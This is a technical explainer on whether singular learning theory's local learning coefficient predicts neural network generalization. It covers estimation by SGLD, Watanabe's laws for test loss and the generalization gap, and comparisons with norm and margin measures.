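# The local learning coefficient as a predictor of generalization, compared with norm, margin and PAC-Bayes measures

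## The quantities involved: test loss, the generalization gap and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes how a neural network's loss behaves near its trained weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a part of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters. Researchers have proposed it as a complexity measure, a number computed only from a trained network and its training data that should predict how well the network generalizes to examples outside its training set.

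Other proposed predictors of generalization include the size of the weights (norms), the correct class's score minus the highest other score (margins), the rise in the loss when the weights move a little (sharpness), and the quantities in PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on the average error of randomly perturbed weights. Large studies tested dozens of these measures and found most of them unreliable. Whether the LLC does any better depends partly on what it should predict, because "generalizes well" has two meanings in this literature, and a model can generalize well in one sense but not the other.

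### Two targets

A network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Call the list w. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take the loss on one example to be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output, a definition that covers both mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The training loss is the average over the n examples used for fitting:

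L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The population loss L(w) is the same quantity averaged over the whole distribution that produced the examples. For real data that distribution is unknown, so L(w) can't be computed. The test loss estimates it by averaging over fresh examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the share of wrong answers instead of the logarithmic loss, so its gap is test error minus training error.

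Here are two invented networks for the same task:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Network A has by far the smaller gap, but Network B is the one to use. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth, whatever the input, is useless, yet its gap is exactly zero because its loss is 2.30 on any data.

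Test loss is training loss plus the generalization gap, so test loss and the gap rank networks identically when all the networks have the same training loss. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and stopped each one when its cross-entropy reached a fixed threshold, which brings the training losses closer together. When training losses differ because some networks trained for longer or with heavier regularization, a measure can predict test loss well and the gap badly, or the reverse.

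The large comparative studies, modeled on the one by Jiang and colleagues, score a measure by how well it ranks networks by generalization gap, while singular learning theory is mainly about test loss. In the theory's best-known formula, which Furman and Lau (2024) restate in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, the Bayesian test loss exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. So a correlation between the LLC and test accuracy is not directly comparable with a weight norm's score against the gap, even if both are numbers between −1 and 1.

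### What a complexity measure may use, and why anyone wants one

Jiang and colleagues let a complexity measure depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set, because then the best measure would be the test loss itself. They also ask that lower complexity usually go with a smaller generalization gap.

When held-out data exist, they are the right way to find out how good a single network is. But the researchers who study these measures mostly want to know why networks generalize, which a test score doesn't explain. A quantity that tracked generalization across architectures, optimizers and datasets would at least be a clue to the cause.

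Another use is model selection. Holding out a validation set leaves fewer examples for training, which matters when data are scarce. Bayesian statisticians have long chosen between models using criteria that need no validation set. One of these is Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), on which the LLC estimator is based.

Jiang and colleagues also mention guarantees for safety-critical uses, but a guarantee from training data alone seems useful mainly where fresh data are hard to get. With 10,000 held-out examples, elementary statistics already gives the error rate of a fixed classifier to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and few theoretical bounds for deep networks are nearly that tight.

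The simplest complexity measure is the parameter count, but it works poorly for deep networks. Lau and colleagues point out that pruning and distillation can shrink a network considerably, so the count is a poor measure of how much information the network holds. Classical alternatives such as the VC dimension describe the whole class of functions that an architecture can express, so two trained networks with the same architecture get the same value, however differently they perform. The LLC is defined for a particular solution, so it can differ between those networks.

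### The local learning coefficient

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers L. Draw a small ball around it, choose a tolerance ε, and measure the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of the minimum. Call this volume V(ε). It shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC is the exponent that governs how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

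Here c is a positive constant, m is a whole number (the multiplicity) and λ, or λ(w*), is the LLC. Watanabe found this law for the whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single point. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, so scaling the tolerance by a factor a scales the volume by a^λ. Halving an already small error requires specifying the weights with about λ more bits. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well as w*.

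The standard examples are two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂², the points with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the exponent of ε is 1 and λ = 1.

For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Restrict both weights to the range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁|·w₂² is below √ε. If |w₂| is less than ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the range qualifies; for larger |w₂|, |w₁| has to be below √ε/w₂². The total area over the four quadrants is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

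At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 19%. If the tolerance is made sixteen times stricter, the disc shrinks to a sixteenth of its area, while the cross shrinks only to about half.

The exponent in the second example comes from w₂, the flatter direction. Alone, w₁² would give 1/2 and w₂⁴ would give 1/4, and their product has the smaller of the two exponents. If two factors tie, as they do in w₁²w₂², the multiplicity is 2 and the logarithm appears. The same surface shows why the coefficient is local. Near the point (1, 0), the loss behaves like w₂⁴ and λ is 1/4, while near (0, 1) it behaves like w₁² and λ is 1/2. Both points have a loss of exactly zero, but their LLCs differ. The smallest LLC among all the global minima is the global learning coefficient, which Watanabe originally studied.

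A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. The loss of a regular model is approximately quadratic near its minimum. V(ε) is then proportional to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters, so the LLC is λ = d/2 at every minimum and depends only on the parameter count. The curvature of the loss affects only the constant c.

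Neural networks are singular, meaning not regular. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs on and blocks negative ones, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can also take any value. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several more ways to change the weights without changing the function, some available everywhere in parameter space and others only at particular solutions or for particular data. These freedoms let λ fall below d/2.

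In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the local learning coefficient, λ, of networks with one hidden layer of K units that square their input. With q inputs and p outputs, and under assumptions that exclude special solutions, λ is half the smaller of K(q + p − 1) and p·q(q + 1)/2. The first number is the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit, because each unit's input and output weights can be rescaled together without changing the network's function. The second is the number of coefficients in that function, and it does not depend on K. A network with 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 100 hidden units has 2,100 weights. A regular model of that size would have λ = 1,050, but the formula gives 367.5, and adding more hidden units would not change this value.

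A smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change λ, as Lau and colleagues prove, and this matters for comparisons with other measures. Such a change scales volumes by a bounded factor, which changes c but not the exponent, so the ReLU network and its rescaled copy have the same LLC.

A low LLC also means only that a function is simple for this model to implement, which need not mean simple in any wider sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w that blends a plain function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂, as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. The plain function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes when w is near zero. They call the example contrived and suspect that real networks are less prone to this, but they haven't proved it.

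### Estimating it from samples

By its definition the LLC needs the population loss, which nobody has, so strictly speaking the true LLC is not a complexity measure in the sense of Jiang and colleagues. Its estimate is. Lau and colleagues put the training loss in place of the population loss, and an average over random samples in place of the volume:

λ̂ = nβ* [ E L_n(w) − L_n(w*) ],  with β* = 1/log n

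The average E is over weight vectors w near w*, which a sampler draws with probability proportional to exp(−nβ* L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). This probability is higher for weights with lower loss and for weights closer to the trained solution w*. The estimate is the average rise in training loss across these draws, multiplied by nβ*, which makes it similar to a sharpness measure. With 50,000 training examples, log n is about 10.8 and nβ* is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46.

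A one-dimensional example shows why an average rise in loss recovers a volume exponent. If the loss above the minimum is w^(2k) and γ is left out, then under a density proportional to exp(−nβ w^(2k)) the average of nβ w^(2k) is exactly 1/(2k), the volume exponent, for any value of nβ. A quadratic direction therefore contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, and a direction along which the loss is constant contributes nothing. Together, d quadratic directions contribute d/2, the value for a regular model. For general singular models the argument needs Watanabe's theorem, which shows that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if β shrinks like 1/log n.

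The term with γ keeps the sampler close to w*. If it is too weak, the sampler may move to a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate can even be negative. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient of the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. When there are problems with the chains, Lau and colleagues advise values of γ between 1 and 10. So far, they have only conjectured that the estimator with this term converges to the true LLC.

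They sample using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which amounts to ordinary training with added noise. Each step takes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights a little downhill and a little back toward w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A sample takes about as much computation as a training step, which makes the method feasible for large networks. However, Furman and Lau note that using small batches removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. Hitchcock and Hoogland also show that the usual convergence theorems for SGLD rest on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, which researchers use to test it.

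In practice, most problems with the estimate come from the step size. If the steps are too small, the chain never settles and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the chain numerically unstable, and the estimate is then too high or overflows. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of every chain in their experiments on deep linear networks and ResNets.

### Checking the estimates against known values

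An estimator with no guarantee of accuracy has to be tested on models whose learning coefficients are known. For deep networks, essentially the only such family is deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A deep linear network computes the same function as a single matrix, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient in 2024.

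Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million, and completed between 54 and 100 runs in each class. The largest networks had up to 40 hidden layers and widths up to 3,000. Each network had 100,000 or a million synthetic training examples. The estimates of λ follow the theoretical values closely in all six classes, even when sampling starts from a minimum found by gradient descent instead of the true parameter. The second result matters because researchers ordinarily use the same data to find w* and to estimate λ around it. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and they lost some runs because the sampling chains diverged.

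Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the minimum over all the best solutions, whereas the sampler measures the local coefficient at one solution that the experimenters picked at random. Lau and colleagues expected the two to be close but said they did not know this for certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the local coefficient. Their own benchmark uses deep linear networks constructed so that the local coefficient is known exactly, and the results are more mixed. Plain SGLD is accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In their tests at those degenerate solutions, its average error is zero at some step size, but a significant share of the chains diverge at that step size. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step to each weight, works over a wider range of step sizes and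 ranks networks by λ more accurately, which matters more for a predictor than the absolute values. However, it overestimates λ at typical solutions.

The estimates have been checked less thoroughly outside the linear case. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with an older, slower sampler that uses all the data at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two agreed almost exactly for dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000. This shows that using small batches barely changes the estimate at this scale, but both samplers could still be wrong. Furman and Lau also rescaled the layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires, but only after they set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

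Exact values are known for some other models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters and surveys earlier results for others, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and three-layer perceptrons. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound for three-layer networks with general analytic activation functions. No comparable result covers the networks people use in practice.

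The true local learning coefficient is not known for any ResNet, the type of convolutional image classifier used in much of this research. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, and they compare only relative values, between networks that differ in one training setting and share the same sampler settings. The true values for language models are also unknown. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models, which have millions to billions of parameters, and describes such values as unrealistic. In those experiments, the theoretically correct β* = 1/log n was too small for stable sampling, so the researchers used another value, and the choice of β affects the estimate.

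## What singular learning theory predicts about test loss and about the gap

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian prediction, which uses all possible weight settings rather than a single one. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the training data and rescaling gives the posterior, which puts more probability on weights that fit the data. The Bayesian prediction averages the output probabilities of all the weight settings, in proportion to their posterior probability. The Bayesian test loss is the loss of this averaged prediction on fresh data, and the Bayesian training loss is its loss on the training data.

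Both have simple formulas when the number of training examples, n, is large. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved them for models that contain the true distribution, and Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, used them to analyse cross-validation. On average over training sets,

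expected test loss ≈ L₀ + λ/n

expected training loss ≈ L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n

expected gap ≈ 2ν/n

Here L₀ is the lowest population loss that any weights in the model achieve, λ is the learning coefficient, and ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. The errors in these approximations shrink faster than 1/n.

λ determines how far the test loss lies above the lowest loss the model can achieve. A higher λ raises the expected training loss and the expected test loss by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them, which depends only on ν.

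According to the formulas, if several networks share the same L₀, the one with the lowest λ has the lowest expected test loss. If they instead share the same training loss, as the networks of Jiang and colleagues roughly do, the ranking depends on ν. L₀ is a property of the population, so nobody can tell from the training data alone whether two networks share it.

### What the singular fluctuation measures

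Calculating ν starts with drawing many weight settings from the posterior. For each training example, the log-probability of the correct output varies across these draws. The functional variance V is the sum of these variances over all the training examples, so it is high when the draws disagree about individual examples. When n is large, ν is half the expected value of V.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a posterior based on all the others, connects this disagreement among posterior draws to the gap. Leaving an example out raises the loss on it by roughly the variance of its log-probability across the draws. If all the draws agree on an example, leaving it out does not change how well the posterior predicts it. The average increase over the n examples is about V/n. The leave-one-out loss has almost the same expected value as the test loss, so V/n estimates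 the gap.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is the Bayesian training loss plus V/n, and its expected value matches the expected test loss up to terms smaller than 1/n. V can be computed without held-out data, so V/n is a complexity measure as Jiang and colleagues define the term. If the theory is right, V/n, rather than the LLC, is the quantity to test against the generalization gap.

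Estimating λ and ν requires different posterior samples. Watanabe's formulas cover posteriors in which the likelihood is raised to a power β, where β = 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference. In singular models ν depends on β but λ does not, so estimating ν for ordinary Bayesian prediction requires draws at β = 1. The LLC estimator uses β* = 1/log n, which spreads the draws more widely. For a single draw, the expected training loss is L₀ + (λ/β − ν)/n. At β*, λ/β equals λ log n, which outweighs ν when n is large, so the estimator recovers λ.

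In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The expected test loss is then L₀ + d/(2n), the expected training loss is L₀ − d/(2n), and the gap is d/n. For a given n, the parameter count therefore determines both the excess test loss and the gap. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is based on this result and adds d/n to the training loss when expressed per example. In singular models, λ and ν generally differ.

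The laws also hold for regression with squared error. Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, considers Gaussian output noise of variance σ² and defines the error as half the squared distance. With β = 1/σ², the ordinary Bayesian choice, the excess test error is σ²λ/n and the gap is 2σ²ν/n.

### Two solutions with different fits

Suppose two solutions to the same task differ in λ and in their best achievable loss, L₀. Solution A is simpler, with λ = 500, but has a higher L₀ of 0.30. Solution B has λ = 1,200 and L₀ = 0.29. These numbers and the values of ν in the table are invented.

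| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| λ | 500 | 1,200 |
| ν | 900 | 600 |
| Test loss at n = 50,000 | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Training loss at n = 50,000 | 0.274 | 0.290 |
| Gap at n = 50,000 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Test loss at n = 200,000 | 0.3025 | 0.2960 |
| Gap at n = 200,000 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With 50,000 examples, A has the lower test loss, because B's larger λ adds 700/50,000 = 0.014 to its loss relative to A's, more than the 0.01 reduction from its better fit. With 200,000 examples, the larger λ adds only 0.0035, so B has the lower loss. The two losses are equal when 700/n = 0.01, at n = 70,000. Because the values of λ are the same at every n, ranking by λ alone always favors A, which is correct only below 70,000 examples.

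The gap is larger for A at both sizes, although A has the lower λ. If ν were 300 for A and 600 for B, the gap would be larger for B. The formulas for the losses do not imply that ν increases with λ.

### Models in which both constants are known

The reversal also occurs in real models. Both constants are known exactly for regular models, even when the model does not contain the true distribution. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) derives the laws for this case, with d/2 in place of λ. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) reports that ν is tr(IJ⁻¹)/2, where I is the average outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood at the best parameters and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss there.

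Suppose we fit two normal models to data from a normal distribution with variance 4. The first has an unknown mean but wrongly fixes the variance at 1. It has one parameter, so λ = 1/2. Since I = 4 and J = 1, ν = 2 and the gap is 4/n. In the second model, both the mean and the variance are unknown. It has two parameters and contains the true distribution, so λ = ν = 1 and the gap is 2/n.

The first model has half the λ of the second and twice the gap. Its assumed noise level is too low, so distant observations affect it too strongly. It also has the higher test loss at any reasonable sample size, because its L₀ is about 2.92, compared with about 2.11 for the second model. Ranking these two models by λ therefore gets the order wrong for both the gap and the test loss.

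For singular models, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. Watanabe tested the law for test loss on reduced-rank regression, which predicts six outputs from six inputs through a layer of H linear units. The true matrix had rank 3, and he averaged over 25 training sets of 500 examples. For H = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the predicted excess losses λ/n were 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034, and the measured averages were 0.028, 0.031, 0.033 and 0.035. Regular models with the same numbers of parameters would have had excess losses of 0.036 to 0.072.

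He also tried H = 1 and H = 2, which are too small to represent the true matrix. Since λ cannot exceed d/2, these models have λ of at most 6 and 12, below the 13.5 of the model with H = 3. Their measured errors were 6.2 and 3.0, at least about a hundred times those of the larger models, because their L₀ is much worse.

The exact value of ν is harder to find for singular models. In 2010, Watanabe described it as unknown for singular models that contain the true distribution, and exact values still seem to be lacking. In the WAIC paper, he estimated λ and ν for a small neural network with three inputs, three outputs and three hidden tanh units. The true function needed only one of the hidden units. A regular model with the same 18 parameters would have λ = ν = 9, but his estimates were λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9. The network's redundancy therefore reduced λ considerably more than ν.

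Watanabe repeated this experiment with 100 training sets of 200 examples. The excess test loss averaged 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between training sets. The theoretical λ is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain any of this variation. WAIC was nearly right on average, but across individual training sets its correlation with the excess test loss was −0.87. Watanabe proved that the excess test loss and the excess cross-validation loss add up to almost exactly 2λ/n for each training set, so when one is unusually low, the other is unusually high. WAIC and cross-validation can therefore compare models on average, but they do not identify which training sets give unusually low test loss.

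### From the posterior to a trained network

In practice, people train one network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and use it alone. The nearest Bayesian equivalent is to draw one weight setting at random from the posterior. By Watanabe's formulas, the expected test loss of a single draw is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n and its expected training loss is L₀ + (λ − ν)/n. The gap is still 2ν/n, but ν now also affects the test loss.

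In Watanabe's tanh network, using a single draw instead of the average would raise the excess test loss from about 0.028 to 0.068. It can also change which solution has the lower test loss. With the values in the table, using single draws moves the crossover from 70,000 examples to 40,000, so at n = 50,000 B already has a lower test loss than A (0.326 versus 0.328).

The law for λ applies even less to maximum likelihood, which picks the weights with the lowest training loss. Watanabe treats maximum likelihood formally as the case of infinite β. If ν(β) stays bounded as β grows, the terms with λ vanish, and the expected test loss becomes L₀ + ν/n, with ν taken at infinite β. In regular models this is again L₀ + d/(2n), the same as for Bayesian averaging.

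Watanabe reports that, in singular models, maximum likelihood has a higher test loss than Bayesian prediction and its estimate often diverges. The test loss of maximum likelihood depends on the maximum of a random function over the set of optimal weights. This maximum represents the best available fit to the noise in the data, and it tends to be higher when the set is larger. The redundancy that lowers λ can therefore make maximum likelihood's test loss worse.

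SGD differs from both of these procedures because it usually stops before reaching the lowest training loss and its noise has a different structure from that of posterior sampling. Whether its solutions behave like posterior draws is an empirical question. Even if they do, their test loss depends on λ + ν.

The laws also require n to be large for a fixed model. Watanabe's simulations used 200 or 500 examples and at most 72 parameters, while many modern networks have more parameters than training examples. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that in high-dimensional networks, the approximation's errors at realistic amounts of data may be very large, possibly exponential in the number of parameters.

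When the loss is almost flat in some directions, a sampled LLC estimate may be a better guide to the test loss than the true λ. Suppose that the loss rises by only 10⁻⁸w² as one weight w varies between −1 and 1. Because the rise is quadratic, this direction contributes 1/2 to λ. But with 50,000 examples, the data barely constrain w, and the direction adds at most 10⁻⁸ to the test loss of a single draw, whereas the asymptotic formula would give about 10⁻⁵ from λ alone. The direction's contribution to a sampled LLC estimate would also be close to zero.

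The original theorems assume that the model contains the true distribution, which no one expects of a neural network trained on photographs or text. Watanabe extended the laws to other cases under a condition he calls renormalizability, which requires that, near the optimum, any change of weights that alters the predicted distribution raises the population loss at least in proportion to the size of the alteration, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The condition always holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but it may fail for a singular model that does not.

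In his counterexample, the data come from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the origin. The model is a normal distribution with one parameter, a, which moves its centre along a curve that passes one unit from the origin. Near a = 0 the curve bends so closely around the origin that the loss rises only as a⁴/2, while the predicted distribution changes as a²/2. The learning coefficient is 1/4, but the difference between the test loss and L₀ shrinks as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. At a million examples, n^(−2/3) is a hundred times larger than 1/n. Nobody has shown that large networks on real data satisfy the condition.

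These laws use the global learning coefficient, but the LLC is defined at the particular solution that training found. Treating a small ball around that solution as the entire parameter space gives a local law. But if the solution is only a local minimum, the ball does not contain the true distribution, even if the full model does, and the local law again needs the renormalizability condition.

Even within one Bayesian model, the global law can require a large n before it applies. If solutions A and B were two regions of the same model, the law would eventually use B's values, L₀ = 0.29 and λ = 1,200. But the posterior weights regions by their free energy, in which λ is multiplied by log n. Ignoring smaller terms, it would concentrate on A until n reached about 965,000, even though A would have the higher test loss from 70,000 examples onward. Watanabe notes that the model with the lowest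 free energy does not in general have the lowest test loss.

### A bound without Bayesian averaging

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, try to connect the LLC to ordinary training. They use covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding the generalization gap. The covering number of a set of functions at scale τ is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of the set lies within τ of one of them. A set with a low covering number contains few substantially different functions, so there are few ways to fit the noise in the training data.

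They consider the loss functions of all networks within a distance δ of a global minimum w₀ of the population loss. For scales τ above Cδ², they prove that

covering number ≤ (1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ)

where λ is the LLC at w₀, and L and C are positive constants. The number of weights does not appear explicitly, so 2λ takes the place of the dimension in the usual bounds.

The proof requires three assumptions. The model must contain a function with the lowest loss that any function could achieve. The loss must be analytic in the weights and the data, which excludes ReLU networks in general. At each global minimum, the covariance matrix of the loss gradients must be no larger than a constant times the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss. The usual logarithmic loss satisfies this third assumption when the other two hold.

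The proof relies mainly on the Hessian at w₀. Its rank r is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward. Moving in these directions changes the loss on individual examples at a rate of at most L, while moving in the other directions changes it by at most Cδ². At scales above Cδ², covering a ball in r dimensions is therefore enough, which gives a bound with exponent r.

Muta and Imaizumi then replace r with 2λ, because another theorem in the paper shows that r is at most 2λ. In suitable coordinates, the loss separates into r quadratic directions, which contribute 1/2 each to λ, and a remainder, which cannot reduce λ. Keeping the Hessian rank r would therefore give a bound at least as tight. The LLC contains more information than the rank because it also counts directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, but this proof puts all those directions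 into the Cδ² term, which is why it has to restrict τ.

From the covering number they derive a bound for trained networks. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)),

population loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

where B is an upper limit on the loss of an example and η is any positive number. Trained weights qualify only if they lie within δ of w₀. With λ = 500, n = 50,000 and L = B = 1, the square-root term is 13.6, although no loss can exceed 1. It would take more than nine million examples to bring the term below 1.

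The bound rises with λ, while in Watanabe's law the gap depends on ν. These results are consistent because an upper bound can depend on a quantity that the gap does not follow. But the constants L, C and δ may differ between minima, so the solution with the lower LLC need not even have the lower bound.

Their experiments test the inequality between the rank and 2λ, and do not measure generalization. In reduced-rank regression with known LLCs, the inequality held at all three solutions they examined. For small networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, twice the estimated LLC was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality.

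### Whether a low λ explains good generalization

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that even if all these premises held, the theory would not explain why neural networks generalize. A typical network can fit its training data with many different functions, most of which do badly on new data, and it can often fit random labels. Skalse says classical learning theory already explains generalization with unlimited data, so what remains to be explained is why training finds one of the good functions when data are limited.

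Unlike some other critics, he thinks that SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling and that assuming an analytic loss is not a serious problem by itself. He objects that a low λ indicates how many ways a model has to represent a function, but not whether the function suits real data. Whether it does depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, but the theory's main results hold for almost any choice of either.

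Skalse gives the example of a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree up to four. The coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 parameters, so many parameter settings produce x⁴. He claims that x⁴ therefore has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data, and that the model would be biased toward it.

The first commenter under the post doubted this, and a calculation supports the doubt. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each squared error has exponent 1/2, whether the product of weights should equal zero, which gives a term such as w₁²w₂², or should equal one. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, and it favours the constant function over x⁴.

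Skalse's general point still holds, because other models do have the property his argument needs. In Lau and colleagues' model that blends a plain function with a lookup table, the lookup table has the lower λ. The commenter also agreed that one can construct such models. He replied that λ measures how complex a distribution is to represent with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to be a model-independent measure like Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

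That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why networks generalize. An explanation would also have to show that the functions with a low λ in real architectures are the ones that suit real data. Skalse thinks this is probably true. His own explanation is that simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. If so, he argues, singular learning theory is unnecessary for explaining generalization.

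In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré agrees that the theory does not yet provide everything people want from it, and suggests saying so at the outset. But he considers Skalse's explanation part of learning theory for singular models, and sees no obstacle to studying how it relates to λ and the singular fluctuation.

The objection weakens the LLC less as a predictor of generalization than as an explanation, because a researcher can predict from a measured λ without knowing why it is low. But a solution that memorizes its training data in a way the model can represent simply could have a low λ and a high L₀, and measuring the LLC would not reveal the high L₀.

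## Norm and margin measures

Researchers used the size of a network's weights to predict generalization long before anyone estimated an LLC. The idea comes from linear models, where a predictor with small weights changes its output slowly as the input changes, which limits its ability to fit noise, however many weights it has. Deep networks have no single natural measure of weight size, and the measures in use can rank the same two networks differently.

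### The definitions

Let W₁, …, W_d be the weight matrices of the d layers. The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² of a matrix W is the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Parameter norm (squared) | Σ ‖W_i‖_F² |
| Distance from initialization (squared) | Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² |
| Product of spectral norms | Π ‖W_i‖₂ |
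| Path norm | √( Σ over paths of Π w² along the path ) |
| Fisher-Rao norm (squared) | wᵀ I(w) w |
| Inverse margin | 1/γ² |

Jiang and colleagues square the spectral product and the path norm, which does not change how they rank networks.

Weight decay penalizes the parameter norm. The distance from initialization measures only how far training moved the weights, because it subtracts their random starting values W_i⁰, which contain no information about the data.

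The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how far a ReLU network's output can move when its input moves by one unit. Each layer's spectral norm is the most that layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and a ReLU never increases that difference. Real networks usually amplify differences much less than the product allows, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most.

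The path norm is the square root of a sum over every path from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. A deep network has far too many paths to list, but squaring every weight, feeding in a vector of ones and adding the outputs gives the same sum in one forward pass.

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, introduced the Fisher-Rao norm. The matrix I(w) is the average, over examples, of the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The squared norm is therefore the average squared rate at which an example's loss changes when all the weights grow in the same proportion. In a ReLU network without biases, making every weight 1% larger makes the output about d% larger, which leads to the formula

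‖w‖²_FR = d² · E[ (∂ℓ/∂f · f)² ]

where f is the output and ℓ the loss. The right-hand side contains only the depth, the outputs and the labels. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function therefore have the same Fisher-Rao norm, and Liang and colleagues note that the parameter, spectral and path norms lack this property.

Depth strongly affects any measure that multiplies over layers. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the squared product is about one million for ten layers and four million for eleven. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that takes the d-th root of the squared product, where d is the number of layers, and multiplies it by d. This version gives 40 for ten layers and 44 for eleven.

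### Why norms need margins

A training example's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Jiang and colleagues take γ to be the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set, so about 90% of the examples have a margin of at least γ. The minimum margin would instead depend on a single unusual example.

A norm or a margin alone is not very informative, because both depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer of a classifier by ten makes its margins, spectral product and path norm ten times larger, but the classifier still assigns every image to the same class. Scaling up the weights could therefore make a bound containing only the margin as small as we like. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) raises this objection to unnormalized bounds. Dividing the spectral product or the path norm by the margin removes the problem.

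Ordinary training also changes the scale of the weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further just by increasing its scores. The loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity, so the norm at the end of training mostly reflects when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues reduced this effect by using the same stopping threshold for every network.

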